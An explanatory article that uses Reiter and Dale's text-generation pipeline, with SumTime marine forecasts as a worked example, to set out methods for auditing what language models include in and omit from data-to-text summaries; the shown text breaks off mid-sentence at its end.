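# Using Reiter and Dale's text-generation pipeline to audit a language model's decisions

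## The text-generation pipeline and the decisions it separates

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text in a human language by computer. Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, traces it to machine translation research in the 1960s and dates its first commercial use to 1992, when the FoG system began producing weather forecasts. For most of that history the input was data rather than prose. Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale's 2000 textbook, as quoted in *A Survey of Natural Language Generation Techniques* (2019), defined the field as producing text "from some underlying non-linguistic representation of information". Researchers now call this branch data-to-text. The input might be a heart-rate trace, a set of election results or the output of a weather simulation, and the text is the few sentences somebody needs in order to use that data.

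A person who turns a table of numbers into a paragraph decides, mostly without noticing, which numbers matter, what comes first, what goes into the same sentence, and what to call things. Reiter and Dale separated these decisions so that a program could make them one at a time. They meant their list as advice on building software, but it can now also help people know what to look for when they check a language model such as ChatGPT, which turns data into text without recording any of these decisions.

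### Six tasks in three modules

In *Building applied natural language generation systems* (1997), Reiter and Dale named six basic tasks. Their 2000 book sorted the tasks into three modules that run one after another, which is why people call the design a pipeline. The table shows the book's grouping as it appears in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017), but leaves out one small task that adds layout marks such as paragraph breaks.

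| Module | Task | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Document planning | Content determination | Which information the text will mention |
| Document planning | Document structuring | The order and grouping of that information |
| Microplanning | Aggregation | Which facts share a sentence, and how they join |
| Microplanning | Lexical choice | Which words express a fact |
| Microplanning | Referring expression generation | Which name, description or pronoun stands for a person or thing |
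| Surface realisation | Realisation | Grammar, word endings and punctuation |

(The 1997 article has "discourse planning" for document structuring and "lexicalization" for lexical choice.)

The microplanning tasks are the least familiar. Reiter gives simple examples in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, a short 1996 paper with the same title as the later book. Aggregation turns "Sam has high blood pressure. Sam has low blood sugar." into "Sam has high blood pressure and low blood sugar." Referring expression generation replaces a second "Mrs Black" with "she". Reiter says that such operations make a text more fluent without changing its information, but this is slightly overstated.

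Gatt and Krahmer, in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), call the tasks nearer the data "early" and the more linguistic ones "late". Researchers widely agree on what the tasks are, but Belz, in *Automatic Generation of Weather Forecast Texts Using Comprehensive Probabilistic Generation-Space Models*, reports little consensus on how to divide them among modules. Researchers also dispute how closely the classical systems followed the pipeline.

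### One marine forecast, from wind data to text

SumTime-Mousam, usually just SumTime, was a rule-based system from the University of Aberdeen that produced marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs. A meteorological company used its output as drafts, which human forecasters then edited. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003), in *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, print the simulated wind data for 12 June 2002 next to the forecast that SumTime made from them. These are the figures for the wind ten metres above the sea:

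| Time | Direction | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 0600 | WSW | 10 |
| 0900 | WSW | 9 |
| 1200 | WSW | 7 |
| 1500 | WSW | 7 |
| 1800 | SW | 7 |
| 2100 | SSW | 8 |
| 0000 | SSW | 10 |

And this is the text: "WSW 8-13 gradually backing SW by early evening and SSW by midnight."

The 2003 paper prints the two ends of the process and not what passed between the modules, so the middle has to be a reconstruction. Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft (2026), in *RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline*, describe what SumTime did at each stage, using another of its forecasts. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives documents that a search has found.)

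Document planning receives the seven rows. For content determination SumTime used a segmentation algorithm, which groups neighbouring readings into stretches with a steady trend and picks out the wind states and changes worth reporting. In the notation that Belz used for SumTime's content, the result for 12 June must have looked roughly like this:

```
[1, WSW, 8, 13, -, -, 0600]
[2, SW,  -, -,  -, -, 1800]
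[3, SSW, -, -,  -, -, 0000]
```

Each row holds a position in the sequence, a direction, a lowest and a highest speed, two slots for gusts, and a time. A dash marks something the text will leave out. Seven readings have become three, and the changes in speed are gone. Document structuring is easy in this domain because the rows are in time order and the whole forecast follows a layout that the forecasting company Weathernews UK recommended.

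Microplanning chooses words for those three rows. The wind turns counter-clockwise from WSW to SW to SSW, so the marine verb is "backing". For a clockwise turn, the verb would be "veering", as in the forecast that Sivaprasad and colleagues use, where the wind goes from SSE round to SSW and the text ends "then veering S by early evening and SSW 18–23 by midnight". For a change in speed, it would be something like "increasing". Reiter explains that SumTime picked the type of verb with a small decision tree trained on human forecasts. The tree used the direction and the lower speed at the start and end of each change to choose a direction verb, a speed verb or a pair of verbs joined by "and".

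SumTime also had to choose words for the times. It turned 1800 into "by early evening", though "late afternoon" was a candidate, and 0000 into "by midnight". Aggregation put both changes in wind direction under a single "backing". Referring expression generation was barely needed, since a heading above the line already names the wind and its height. Microplanning produces a sentence plan containing the verb *back*, the modifier *gradually*, the two directions the wind backs to, and a time phrase for each.

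Surface realisation receives the sentence plan, makes "backing" out of *back*, puts in the "and" and the hyphen, and adds the full stop.

### Why this design can be audited

A rig manager who had the data might object to this forecast. The table has the wind in the SSW at 2100, and the text gives midnight. The text is strictly correct, because a wind that has arrived by nine has also arrived by twelve, but anyone planning a crane operation would expect a later shift. Either the segmentation kept only the end of the turn, so that the document plan already contained 0000, or the plan contained 2100 and the rule for time phrases changed it to "by midnight". The developers could find out which by checking the intermediate representation (the product that one stage passes to the next). The simulated wind also dips to 7 knots from midday to early evening, a knot below the range in the text, and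 the document plan would show that this dip was dropped before any words were chosen.

Reiter prints every intermediate representation for a toy system called DrivingFeedback, which reports on speeding from GPS data. A full report runs to several paragraphs, but the example covers about twenty seconds of driving and produces one sentence: "You sped twice on King Street." The driver had also sped once on St Machar Drive. A reader who has only the sentence cannot tell whether the program missed that incident or found it and dropped it, which are different faults with different remedies. The intermediate representations show that the program found it. Two extra stages, which Reiter put before document planning for systems that start from raw sensor data, list three stretches of speeding and group the two on King Street. Document planning then discards the one on St Machar Drive as unimportant.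 In the middle of the first stretch, one reading falls back to the limit of 30, and the program treats it as noise. Without that rule, the count for King Street would have been three.

Separate stages can also be tested separately. According to Belz, SumTime could run without its content-determination module, on content that somebody else supplied. (SumTime's remaining stages shared one module, so the software did not separate every stage that the textbook does.) Belz gave it the content of a human forecast for 5 October 2000, which ended with the wind variable at 4 to 8 knots by 2400. The human forecaster had written "THEN FALLING VARIABLE 4-8 BY LATE EVENING". SumTime produced "THEN BECOMING VARIABLE 10 OR LESS BY MIDNIGHT". Since the content was the same, every difference must come from the later stages. SumTime's "10 or less" is vaguer than "4-8", so information was lost in a module that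 was supposed to deal only with wording.

Correction is local in the same way. When a wind rose steadily through the day, human forecasters most often left out the time at which it would reach its final speed. They did this in 33% of such cases in the 1,099 forecasts that Reiter and colleagues collected, compared with 14% for the next most common choice, "later". The researchers therefore gave SumTime a rule to leave the time out. Experts who reviewed the resulting forecasts said they should include "by midnight", because a reader should not have to remember when the forecast period ends. The fault lay in that one rule, which was based on the choices of people who were probably short of time.

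Forecasters sometimes meant different times by the same phrase. Reiter recounts that one forecaster used "by evening" for 1800 in 30 cases out of 47, while another used it for midnight in 80 out of 91. The developers had trained a readable model to choose time phrases, with the forecaster's identity among its inputs. By inspecting the model, they found the phrases whose meaning depended on the forecaster, and they adapted it so that it never chose them. It could still choose "by midnight" because everybody used that phrase to mean 0000. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues found major differences of this kind in how forecasters put numbers into words, both in which near-synonyms they preferred and in what they meant by them.

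A readable rule can still be wrong. One meteorologist gave the SumTime team a spreadsheet with exact thresholds for reporting a change in wind speed: 10 knots if the final speed was 15 or less, 5 knots if it was between 15 and 40, and 10 knots above that. This was sensible, because moderate changes matter to a supply boat only in middling winds. Light winds hardly affect it, and crews will not try to unload in very heavy ones. But when Reiter and colleagues compared the thresholds with what forecasters wrote, changes in the slope of the data matched the forecasts better than the size of the change did, and the meteorologist agreed that using slope was probably better. The team found flaws in the knowledge they got from every method they tried, and their experts disagreed with one another. The pipeline provides a place to look for each flaw and something definite for the experts to disagree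 about.

Rule-based text-generation systems also take a lot of work to build. Reiter concedes that a system with wide coverage may need thousands of rules. He co-founded a company that built such systems, so he has a stake in the comparison.

### Training from end to end

An end-to-end model turns input into text without requiring an intermediate representation. Its developers write no rules for it. They collect inputs, such as wind tables, each paired with a text that a person wrote for it. They then adjust a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, until it reproduces the texts well.

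The network produces text one word at a time. (Strictly the unit is a token, which can be a piece of a word.) Given the input and the words so far, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text *w*₁ … *w*ₙ for an input *x* is therefore a product:

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

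Training pushes this number up for the human texts. At each position, the training program looks up the probability the network gave the word the person used, and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. If the forecaster wrote "backing" and the network had given that word a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times.

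The training penalty applies only to words. One network may favour "veering" where the human wrote "backing", and another may favour a full stop where the human went on to describe a further change of wind. A SumTime developer would call the first a fault in lexical choice and the second a fault in content determination. In training, both are low probabilities for the human's next word, and both corrections adjust the same parameters. The procedure does not require a document plan or reward the network for having one.

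General-purpose models such as ChatGPT go through more stages of training, but the same gap remains. They first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of internet text. Developers then train them on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's judgements of the model's own responses, so that a user can paste in a table and ask for a forecast. Some systems that use a neural network are not end-to-end. Reiter describes a Facebook weather assistant in which other components chose the content and specified, for instance, that rain on Sunday contrasts with sun on Saturday. The network, trained on 25,000 examples, supplied only the language, and anyone could read its input.

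### Decisions buried in a network

Reiter holds that every data-to-text system has to find patterns in the data, decide which are useful to the reader, put them in order, express them in words and get the grammar right. A neural model that does it all in a single step still has to make these choices, he writes, "even if these decisions are buried in a neural network". Sivaprasad and colleagues similarly hold that neural models keep the pipeline's functions but leave them implicit, spread across what the network has learned.

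Both arguments are based on what the task requires, not on measurements inside a model, and Sivaprasad and colleagues say that theirs is a conceptual analysis. In one sense the claim is hard to deny, because every finished text can be described as a set of answers to Reiter and Dale's questions. For example, a forecast either mentions the dip to 7 knots or it doesn't, and it has to use some verb for a turning wind.

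But that sense is fairly weak. The content that Belz supplied to SumTime for 5 October 2000 came from a text that a person had already written. Belz worked backwards, matching the speeds and directions in human forecasts to rows in the data, and left the time blank where no match was good enough. The method works whether or not the forecasters ever had such a list in mind. One can derive a document plan from any text about data, no matter who or what wrote it, or how.

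Even a program much simpler than a neural network can appear to make decisions that its developer made. Reiter gives a template for basketball results, a sentence with gaps in it, which reports that one team "destroyed" the other if the margin was 20 points or more, "edged" it if the margin was under 5, and otherwise "defeated" it. The program chooses the verb each time it runs. The sentence also always includes the score, because the developer decided that once, when writing the template. Somebody going through a hundred of these reports would naturally record the inclusion of the score as a decision the program made about content. A neural model could have many similar habits, learned from its training texts, which look in the output exactly like choices about the case at hand.

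Reiter asked ChatGPT for a short forecast from a day's weather data. The wind stayed between 9 and 12 throughout, but the text began "Expect a day with changing wind speeds and temperatures." Reiter objects that such a wind is pretty stable. In SumTime, one could check whether the content module had passed on an insignificant change or the microplanner had chosen a bad word for a steady wind. ChatGPT may also have written the sentence because forecasts often open this way, without assessing the data at all.

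So Reiter's claim leaves open whether the stages describe only the text or also what the model does. If they describe only the text, an auditor can still compare it with the data, decision by decision, and report what is missing or badly put. But the auditor could explain how a fault arose, or predict whether it will return when the request is reworded, only if something in the network corresponded to the decision and changing it changed the forecast.

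## Preparing an audit: the record, the samples and the strength of the claim

An auditor should decide what they want to be able to claim before collecting any texts, because stronger claims need evidence that the texts alone cannot supply. The example used here is a company's quarterly record. The record and all the counts given for it are invented.

| Item | This quarter |
|---|---|
| Revenue | up 4% |
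| Profit | down 12% |
| Product recall | one |
| Staff | up from 400 to 430 |

The auditor gives this record to a language model 100 times and asks for a two-sentence summary each time. Four facts only just fit into two sentences, so the model has to join some of them and may well leave something out.

### Three strengths of claim

Suppose that many of the summaries leave out the recall. The weakest claim the auditor can make is that the recall is missing from a certain number of these 100 texts. To support it, the auditor needs the record, the texts and a reliable way of matching the texts to the record. This claim may be enough for a company deciding whether to publish such summaries.

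A stronger claim says what changes the model's choice. The model may drop the recall because it comes third in the record, or because it is the only item without a percentage or a headcount. To test the first explanation, the auditor moves the recall to the top, changes nothing else, collects another 100 summaries and compares the counts. If the recall now appears much more often, its position affects whether the model mentions it. This is evidence about cause, but very different processes inside the network could produce the same pattern.

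The strongest claim identifies the internal process that made the choice, for example that the network had decided to leave out the recall before it produced the first word. To support such a claim, an auditor has to find activity inside the network that corresponds to the decision, change that activity while keeping the input the same, and see whether this adds or removes the recall. Customers of a commercial model usually cannot access its internal activity. They can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is also generated text and needs checking like the rest.

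A paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026) makes a related distinction between evaluation (measuring performance) and assessment (analysing mechanisms and real-world behaviour). It argues that researchers now often rely on evaluation alone where a benchmark score cannot show what a model is doing. Changing the input and counting again is somewhere between the two.

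### Fixing the input and dividing it into units

The input is everything the model receives. For the quarterly record, that includes the order of the rows, their labels, the wording of the request and any standing instructions the software adds. The auditor writes all of this down, along with the exact version of the model and its temperature, the setting that governs how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. Without these notes, the auditor couldn't rule out a software update as the cause of a difference between Monday's summaries and Friday's.

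Next, the auditor divides the record into content units, the facts that a text can mention or omit. The obvious division gives four, but the change in staff from 400 to 430 could be one fact, or each figure could be a separate fact. It is also unclear whether "the company now employs 430 people" counts as mentioning the change. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) notes that researchers who check texts fact by fact have no agreed definition of a single fact. In its annotation experiments, people and language models disagreed substantially about how many facts a text contained and how large each one was. There may be no correct answer for the staff figures. The auditor has to pick a rule before reading the summaries and keep to it, since a rule chosen afterwards can make an omission appear or disappear.

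Written guidelines can improve agreement between annotators considerably. In *FECT* (2025), two annotators first judged whether claims about call-centre conversations were factual without any guidelines, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.28. It rose to 0.58 with guidelines for splitting each claim into minimal units, separating concrete words from interpretive ones, and checking the relations between the units.

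Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rate. The correction matters for a unit that nearly every summary mentions. If two annotators each mark revenue as present in 90% of the texts, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

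### Sampling many outputs

The program picks among likely words, so one summary is only one of many the model could have produced. If the model mentions the recall half the time, a single summary will make it look as if the model always mentions it or never does. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely word, which makes the output more repeatable but hides how close the decision was. The auditor therefore collects many summaries at the setting real users will have, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier summaries cannot influence later ones.

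When a unit appears in a share *p* of *n* summaries, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a unit in 50 summaries out of 100, the margin is 10 percentage points. Comparing two versions of the record involves the uncertainty in both, so the margin on the difference is about 14 points. A rise from 50 mentions to 60 would therefore be weak evidence that changing the record had any effect. With 400 summaries of each version, the margin on the difference falls to 7 points. Even a unit that never appears in 100 summaries could have a true rate of about 3%.

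This precision applies only to one record. A hundred summaries of one quarter can't show how the model treats recalls in general. To learn that, the auditor needs many different records, perhaps with fewer summaries of each.

### Matching the texts to the record

For each summary, the auditor now marks every unit as stated correctly, stated wrongly or absent, and separately lists as additions anything that matches no unit. The auditor checks the text against the record to find errors and additions, and the record against the text to find omissions. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, automated both checks. They used templates to turn the data into simple sentences, then used a neural model to test whether the text followed from the data and whether the data followed from the text.

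The best-known manual method covers only the errors and additions. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three annotators read each of 21 basketball stories written by neural systems. The annotators marked each mistake, corrected it, and put it into one of six categories: number, name, word, context (a phrase that misleads because of what surrounds it), not checkable, or other. The researchers combined the three sets of marks by majority vote and found 418 errors, about 20 per story. The stories averaged 289 words. Each one cost around $30 to annotate and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

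Finding annotators was difficult. Of the 18 crowdworkers who tried the qualifying task, ten made no effort and four failed. The three who did the main task agreed well on error type, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.79 after Thomson and Reiter had corrected marks that broke their guidelines. Agreement varied a lot by category. All three gave the same verdict on 124 of the 184 number errors but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. When one annotator disagreed with the other two, that annotator had most often marked nothing, and Thomson and Reiter usually found that he or she had missed a real error.

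Some of the disagreements matter for an audit by stages. Lou Williams scored 14 points with 1 rebound, and Solomon Hill scored 30 with 6. If a story gives Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds, it contains either two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose whichever reading has fewer mistakes, which is sensible for counting errors. But an auditor would want to know whether the model took the wrong facts from the data or attached the wrong name to the right ones, and the sentence alone doesn't show which happened. Thomson and Reiter had also tried more linguistic categories, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them. It seems safer to have annotators mark plain errors and to decide later which stage each one belongs to. Sivaprasad and colleagues recommend fine-grained annotation of this kind for checking word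 choice and aggregation, though they did not test it.

Thomson and Reiter count a statement as an error only if it is false in the real world, because readers care about truth. If a story correctly guesses the next opponent when the system had no data about the next game, they don't count the guess as an error. An auditor studying a model's decisions should depart from their method on this one point and list the guess as an addition, since the model included something that was not in its input.

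Marking errors also does not show what a text leaves out. Thomson and Reiter contrast their approach with the Pyramid method from summarisation research, which checks whether expected content is present but does not look for mistakes in unexpected content. An audit needs to check for both errors and omissions, which is why it needs the list of units.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives a good reason not to ask annotators for a single verdict on each summary, even though doing so would save time. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with people's verdicts on the whole summaries. On two of four collections, the human verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest one, whichever of the five models did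 the scoring, as if people were accepting summaries that were mostly right. On the other two collections, this held for three of the five models. The researchers also looked at summaries that people had called faithful although all five models had marked at least one sentence as unsupported. Of the 78 such sentences they checked by hand, 61 were unfaithful.

### Language models as judges

At Thomson and Reiter's rates, checking a few thousand short summaries would cost a great deal, so many researchers now use another language model instead. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, put the price of annotating a thousand texts at about $500 for crowdworkers and $3.60 for the model o3-mini. When they checked samples by hand, just under half of the models' annotations were fully correct, compared with 45% of those by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. Newer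 models may well do better. The crowdworkers' result is perhaps more worrying, since researchers normally use human annotations to decide whether a model is good enough.

Agreement is poor when annotators can mark any stretch of text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between human annotators marking translation errors was at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that models scored between 0.39 and 0.44. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), agreement between two people marking errors in summaries was 0.20 on a strict measure and 0.34 on a looser one, and GPT-4o's agreement with one of them was lower, at 0.09 and 0.19. Asking whether a summary mentions the recall is easier, because nobody has to decide where an error begins and ends, but it is harder to judge whether "a challenging quarter" counts as mentioning the fall in profit.

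Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, says that model judges work well in some cases but not in others, and that many researchers use them without checking which applies. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (*Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations*) searched 24,291 papers by keyword and found that a substantial share of those using model judges reported no human validation. Crowdworkers are not a safe alternative because, as Reiter points out, they may be using a language model to do the task. He sees a shift towards evaluation by knowledgeable people who mark specific problems.

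An audit can go wrong if the judge is harsher on one version of the input than on another. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem when testing whether models are less faithful to data that contradict what they learned in training. Nine models put short lists of facts into sentences. Some facts were true, some involved invented people and places, and some were false because the researchers had swapped in another real name or date. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the false facts lowered scores by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judging the same texts, the drop was 0.18, which on its own would have looked like a clear finding about the nine models.

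DeepSeek's overall agreement with people did not reveal this, since 81% of its scores were within a point of the human score on the 540 texts that the researchers had used to tune its instructions. On 108 fresh texts, its score equalled the human score 48% of the time, compared with about 70% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. So an auditor who uses a model judge should check it against human labels on texts that were not used to write its instructions, separately for each version of the record. Kochelka and colleagues also ran each judge twice on the same texts, and 11% of DeepSeek's scores and 9% of Kimi's changed. The judges cannot measure an effect smaller than this variation. When the researchers told DeepSeek which facts were true, invented or false, 23.5% of its scores changed and its agreement with people fell, so it is best not to tell the judge which version it is scoring.

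### Changing one property of the input

The auditor can start changing the original record once they have a reliable count for it. This is difficult because one edit can change several things at once. Moving the recall to the top also pushes revenue into second place. Raising the final staff figure from 430 to 600 also makes staff growth, which was modest, the most striking fact in the record. Trying several orders or several figures helps to separate these effects.

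Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, tested how the format of the data affects errors. They took 30 professional basketball games from December 2024 and January 2025, after the release of the two models they were testing, so that the models could not have seen the results in training. For each game, they prepared the log of every play in three formats. The unstructured version kept the original descriptions, such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". Another put the player, the type of shot, the distance and so on into separate columns. The last used JSON, a format that labels every value and nests related values together. Each model summarised each game once in each format, which gave 180 summaries, and an annotator marked 3,312 errors in them with an adapted version of Thomson and Reiter's method. These are the average numbers of errors per 100 words:

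| Input format | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Rows and columns | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. This is strong evidence that the way the data was presented affected the models' errors, but the formats differed in more than structure. The researchers adjusted the wording of the prompt for each format. The unstructured logs also gave players' initials where the others gave full names, and Sundararajan and colleagues think this caused some of the wrong names. The initials cannot have caused most of the difference, at least for Llama, whose name errors averaged 0.66 per 100 words over the three formats. Even if all of those errors had come from the unstructured logs, they would account for only about 2 of the 4.9 errors per 100 words that separate those logs from JSON. Length varied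 too, from about 13,000 tokens for the unstructured logs to over 70,000 for JSON. One would expect a longer input to be harder, so the difference in length probably makes the benefit of structure look smaller than it is.

The study generated one summary per condition at temperature 0, so it does not measure how much a model's errors vary when it summarises the same log again. Using 30 games partly makes up for this. A second annotator checked only 9 of the 180 summaries. The two annotators agreed on 96% of number errors, 57% of factual errors in wording and 31% of errors involving subjective wording, so the results for numbers are more reliable than those for wording.

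Counting errors per 100 words can also mislead when one model reports more figures than another. Llama made about twice as many number errors per 100 words as Qwen (1.82 against 0.93), but it also put 8 to 12 figures into its account of each quarter of a game, compared with Qwen's 5 or 6, and its summaries were shorter. The two may have been about equally reliable per figure. If so, the difference came mostly from the content Llama selected.

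The study did not count omissions, which can increase even when content errors fall. Reiter (2024) describes earlier work by Sundararajan in which restructuring and correcting the input tables reduced content errors by 52% for a small Llama 2 model and 76% for a larger one. Omissions increased, however, and Reiter did not know why.

### Reiter's verdict in 2023 and measurements since

Reiter put two extra stages, signal analysis and data interpretation, before the three original modules. Signal analysis finds patterns in the data, and data interpretation works out what they mean for the user. In June 2023, his *LLMs and Data-to-text* assessed how well language models did at all five stages. They were very good at microplanning and surface realisation, at least on academic benchmarks, and much less good at document planning, although he thought this might change. They were poor at signal analysis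 and data interpretation, and he called it a mistake to expect them to do these tasks. He advised computing the insights with other software and giving them to the model to write up. He based all this on simple experiments and conversations with academics and companies.

The verdict on data interpretation is now out of date, at least for small tables. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, gave four open models 100 artificial tables of 15 rows each and asked for 20 statements about each table, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Programs written by language models then checked each statement against the table. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was right only 48.7% of the time, but both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were right at least 90% of the time. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the automatic verdicts for the larger GPT-OSS model. The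 study measured only whether the statements were true. One example is the statement that every patient in a table has a systolic blood pressure between 112 and 156, which could be true but of no use to a doctor. Reiter was asking for key insights, which are harder to check with a program.

Faithfulness on short texts has also improved, though it is hard to say by how much. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, found that ChatGPT inserted unsupported information in about 10–15% of cases. In the 2026 experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, Kimi K3 flagged unsupported information in under 1% of the texts by the two largest models and missing facts in at most 0.5%. DeepSeek, judging the same models, flagged unsupported information in 3% to 11% of texts, depending on whether the model being tested had treated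 the facts as true, invented or false.

Some developers still follow Reiter's advice. The system in *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (2026) computes basic insights with predefined templates, drops those that are too far from the user's topic, and groups the rest into sections. GPT-5.5 combines basic insights into more complex ones and writes the report.

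These studies provide much less evidence about document planning. Kochelka and colleagues asked for every fact to go into the text, and Eida and colleagues asked for 20 statements whatever the table contained, so neither experiment tested how well a model chooses what to leave out.

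## Checking what the model chose to say and what it left out

Content determination leaves clear evidence when the auditor has the input and can see which parts of it reached the text. An answer to an open question has no input record to compare it with. For each content unit, the auditor calculates an inclusion rate, the share of summaries that mention the unit, and an omission rate, the share that don't. If 35 of the 100 summaries mention the recall, its inclusion rate is 35%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 44%, and its omission rate is 65%.

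A summary that reports two recalls still counts as a mention, because the model picked the right fact and then got it wrong.

### How a faithful summary can mislead

One of the hundred summaries might read: "Revenue grew 4% this quarter. The company also expanded its staff from 400 to 430." Both sentences match the record, so the summary would get a perfect score for faithfulness. But an investor who read only this would think the company had a good quarter, when its profit fell 12% and it had to recall a product. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that such omissions are hard to detect because they leave no words in the output to check.

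The omission rates for single units do not show how often two units are missing from the same summary. If profit is missing from 20 summaries and the recall from 65, anywhere from 0 to 20 summaries could be missing both. So the auditor also has to count combinations of omissions, at least those that would change a reader's conclusion.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which deals with misinformation in news, lists eight common types of omission. One of them, severity omission, leaves out whatever shows that a situation is serious, as the summary above does. Another, comparative omission, leaves out a figure that readers need to judge another figure. "The company employs 430 people" is an example, because readers can't tell whether 430 is good news without the earlier figure of 400. An auditor who treated the staff row as a single unit would not notice that the 400 was missing.

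### Which omissions are errors

Every summary leaves something out, so a high omission rate is not in itself a fault. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) count a sentence from a patient's record that is missing from the summary as an omission only if it is salient, meaning a clinician would have included its content. Comparing the summary with its source shows whether a fact is covered, but whether the fact is salient depends on who will read the summary and why. For example, a personnel manager might want the staff figures and not need the recall.

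Judgements of importance are unstable unless someone writes down a standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models' agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.18). When two models followed a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but the researchers had also changed the pair of models and the set of details, so the rubric may not explain all of the difference. For the quarterly record, the auditor should decide which facts an investor needs, and should do so before looking at any counts.

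Lin and colleagues used clinicians' past summaries as their standard for what a summary should include. They trained a model on the records of 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician's summary would cover. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 further admissions, and for each summary their system listed the ten most salient sentences that seemed to be missing. Two clinicians reviewed the 250 candidates. At least one clinician confirmed 141 as clinically meaningful omissions, or 5.6 per summary, and both confirmed 71, or 2.8 per summary. The true number could be higher, since nobody searched the whole record for other omissions. It could also be lower, because the lists contained no decoys to test how readily the clinicians agreed with a suggestion.

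Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patients' charts. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations (invented or erroneous information) 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the model had received. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The counts include only the problems that busy physicians noticed and took the time to report. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI note-takers most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients had described.

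People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it did not omit important information. A model's omission rate is therefore much more informative when compared with the rate for people doing the same task.

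An auditor also has to check that the model was responsible for an omission. Kahl and colleagues' tool could handle only 8,192 tokens. This limit, which was the subject of 27 comments, sometimes kept relevant notes out of the input. Software can also remove text after the model has written it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a summary that the model gpt-6-luna rewrote repeatedly as new conversations came in. A line about a user's favourite skincare brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93% by session 30. It disappeared over the next five sessions, when every rewrite was too long and the software cut off the end. Somebody who saw only the final text would probably conclude that the model had judged the line unimportant.

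### Why "Is anything missing?" is a poor question

A language model can do the counting, but the auditor has to ask it about one fact at a time. Fox and colleagues, who work for an AI evaluation company, built 500 pairs of medical notes that were identical except that one note had a single fact removed, added or altered. They then measured how often a language-model judge scored the flawed note lower than the other, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote did not produce a usable detector.

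Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both still missed most omissions, and they did worst when the note still stated the omitted fact elsewhere. This was common, since the complete notes stated about a third of their facts more than once.

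The list of content units already covers the first half of this work. For the quarterly record, the auditor asks the judge 400 small questions, such as whether this summary mentions the recall, and never asks whether a summary is complete.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to detect omissions without searching the summary at all. They change one fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds", and keep the summary fixed. Then they measure how much less probable the model finds that summary:

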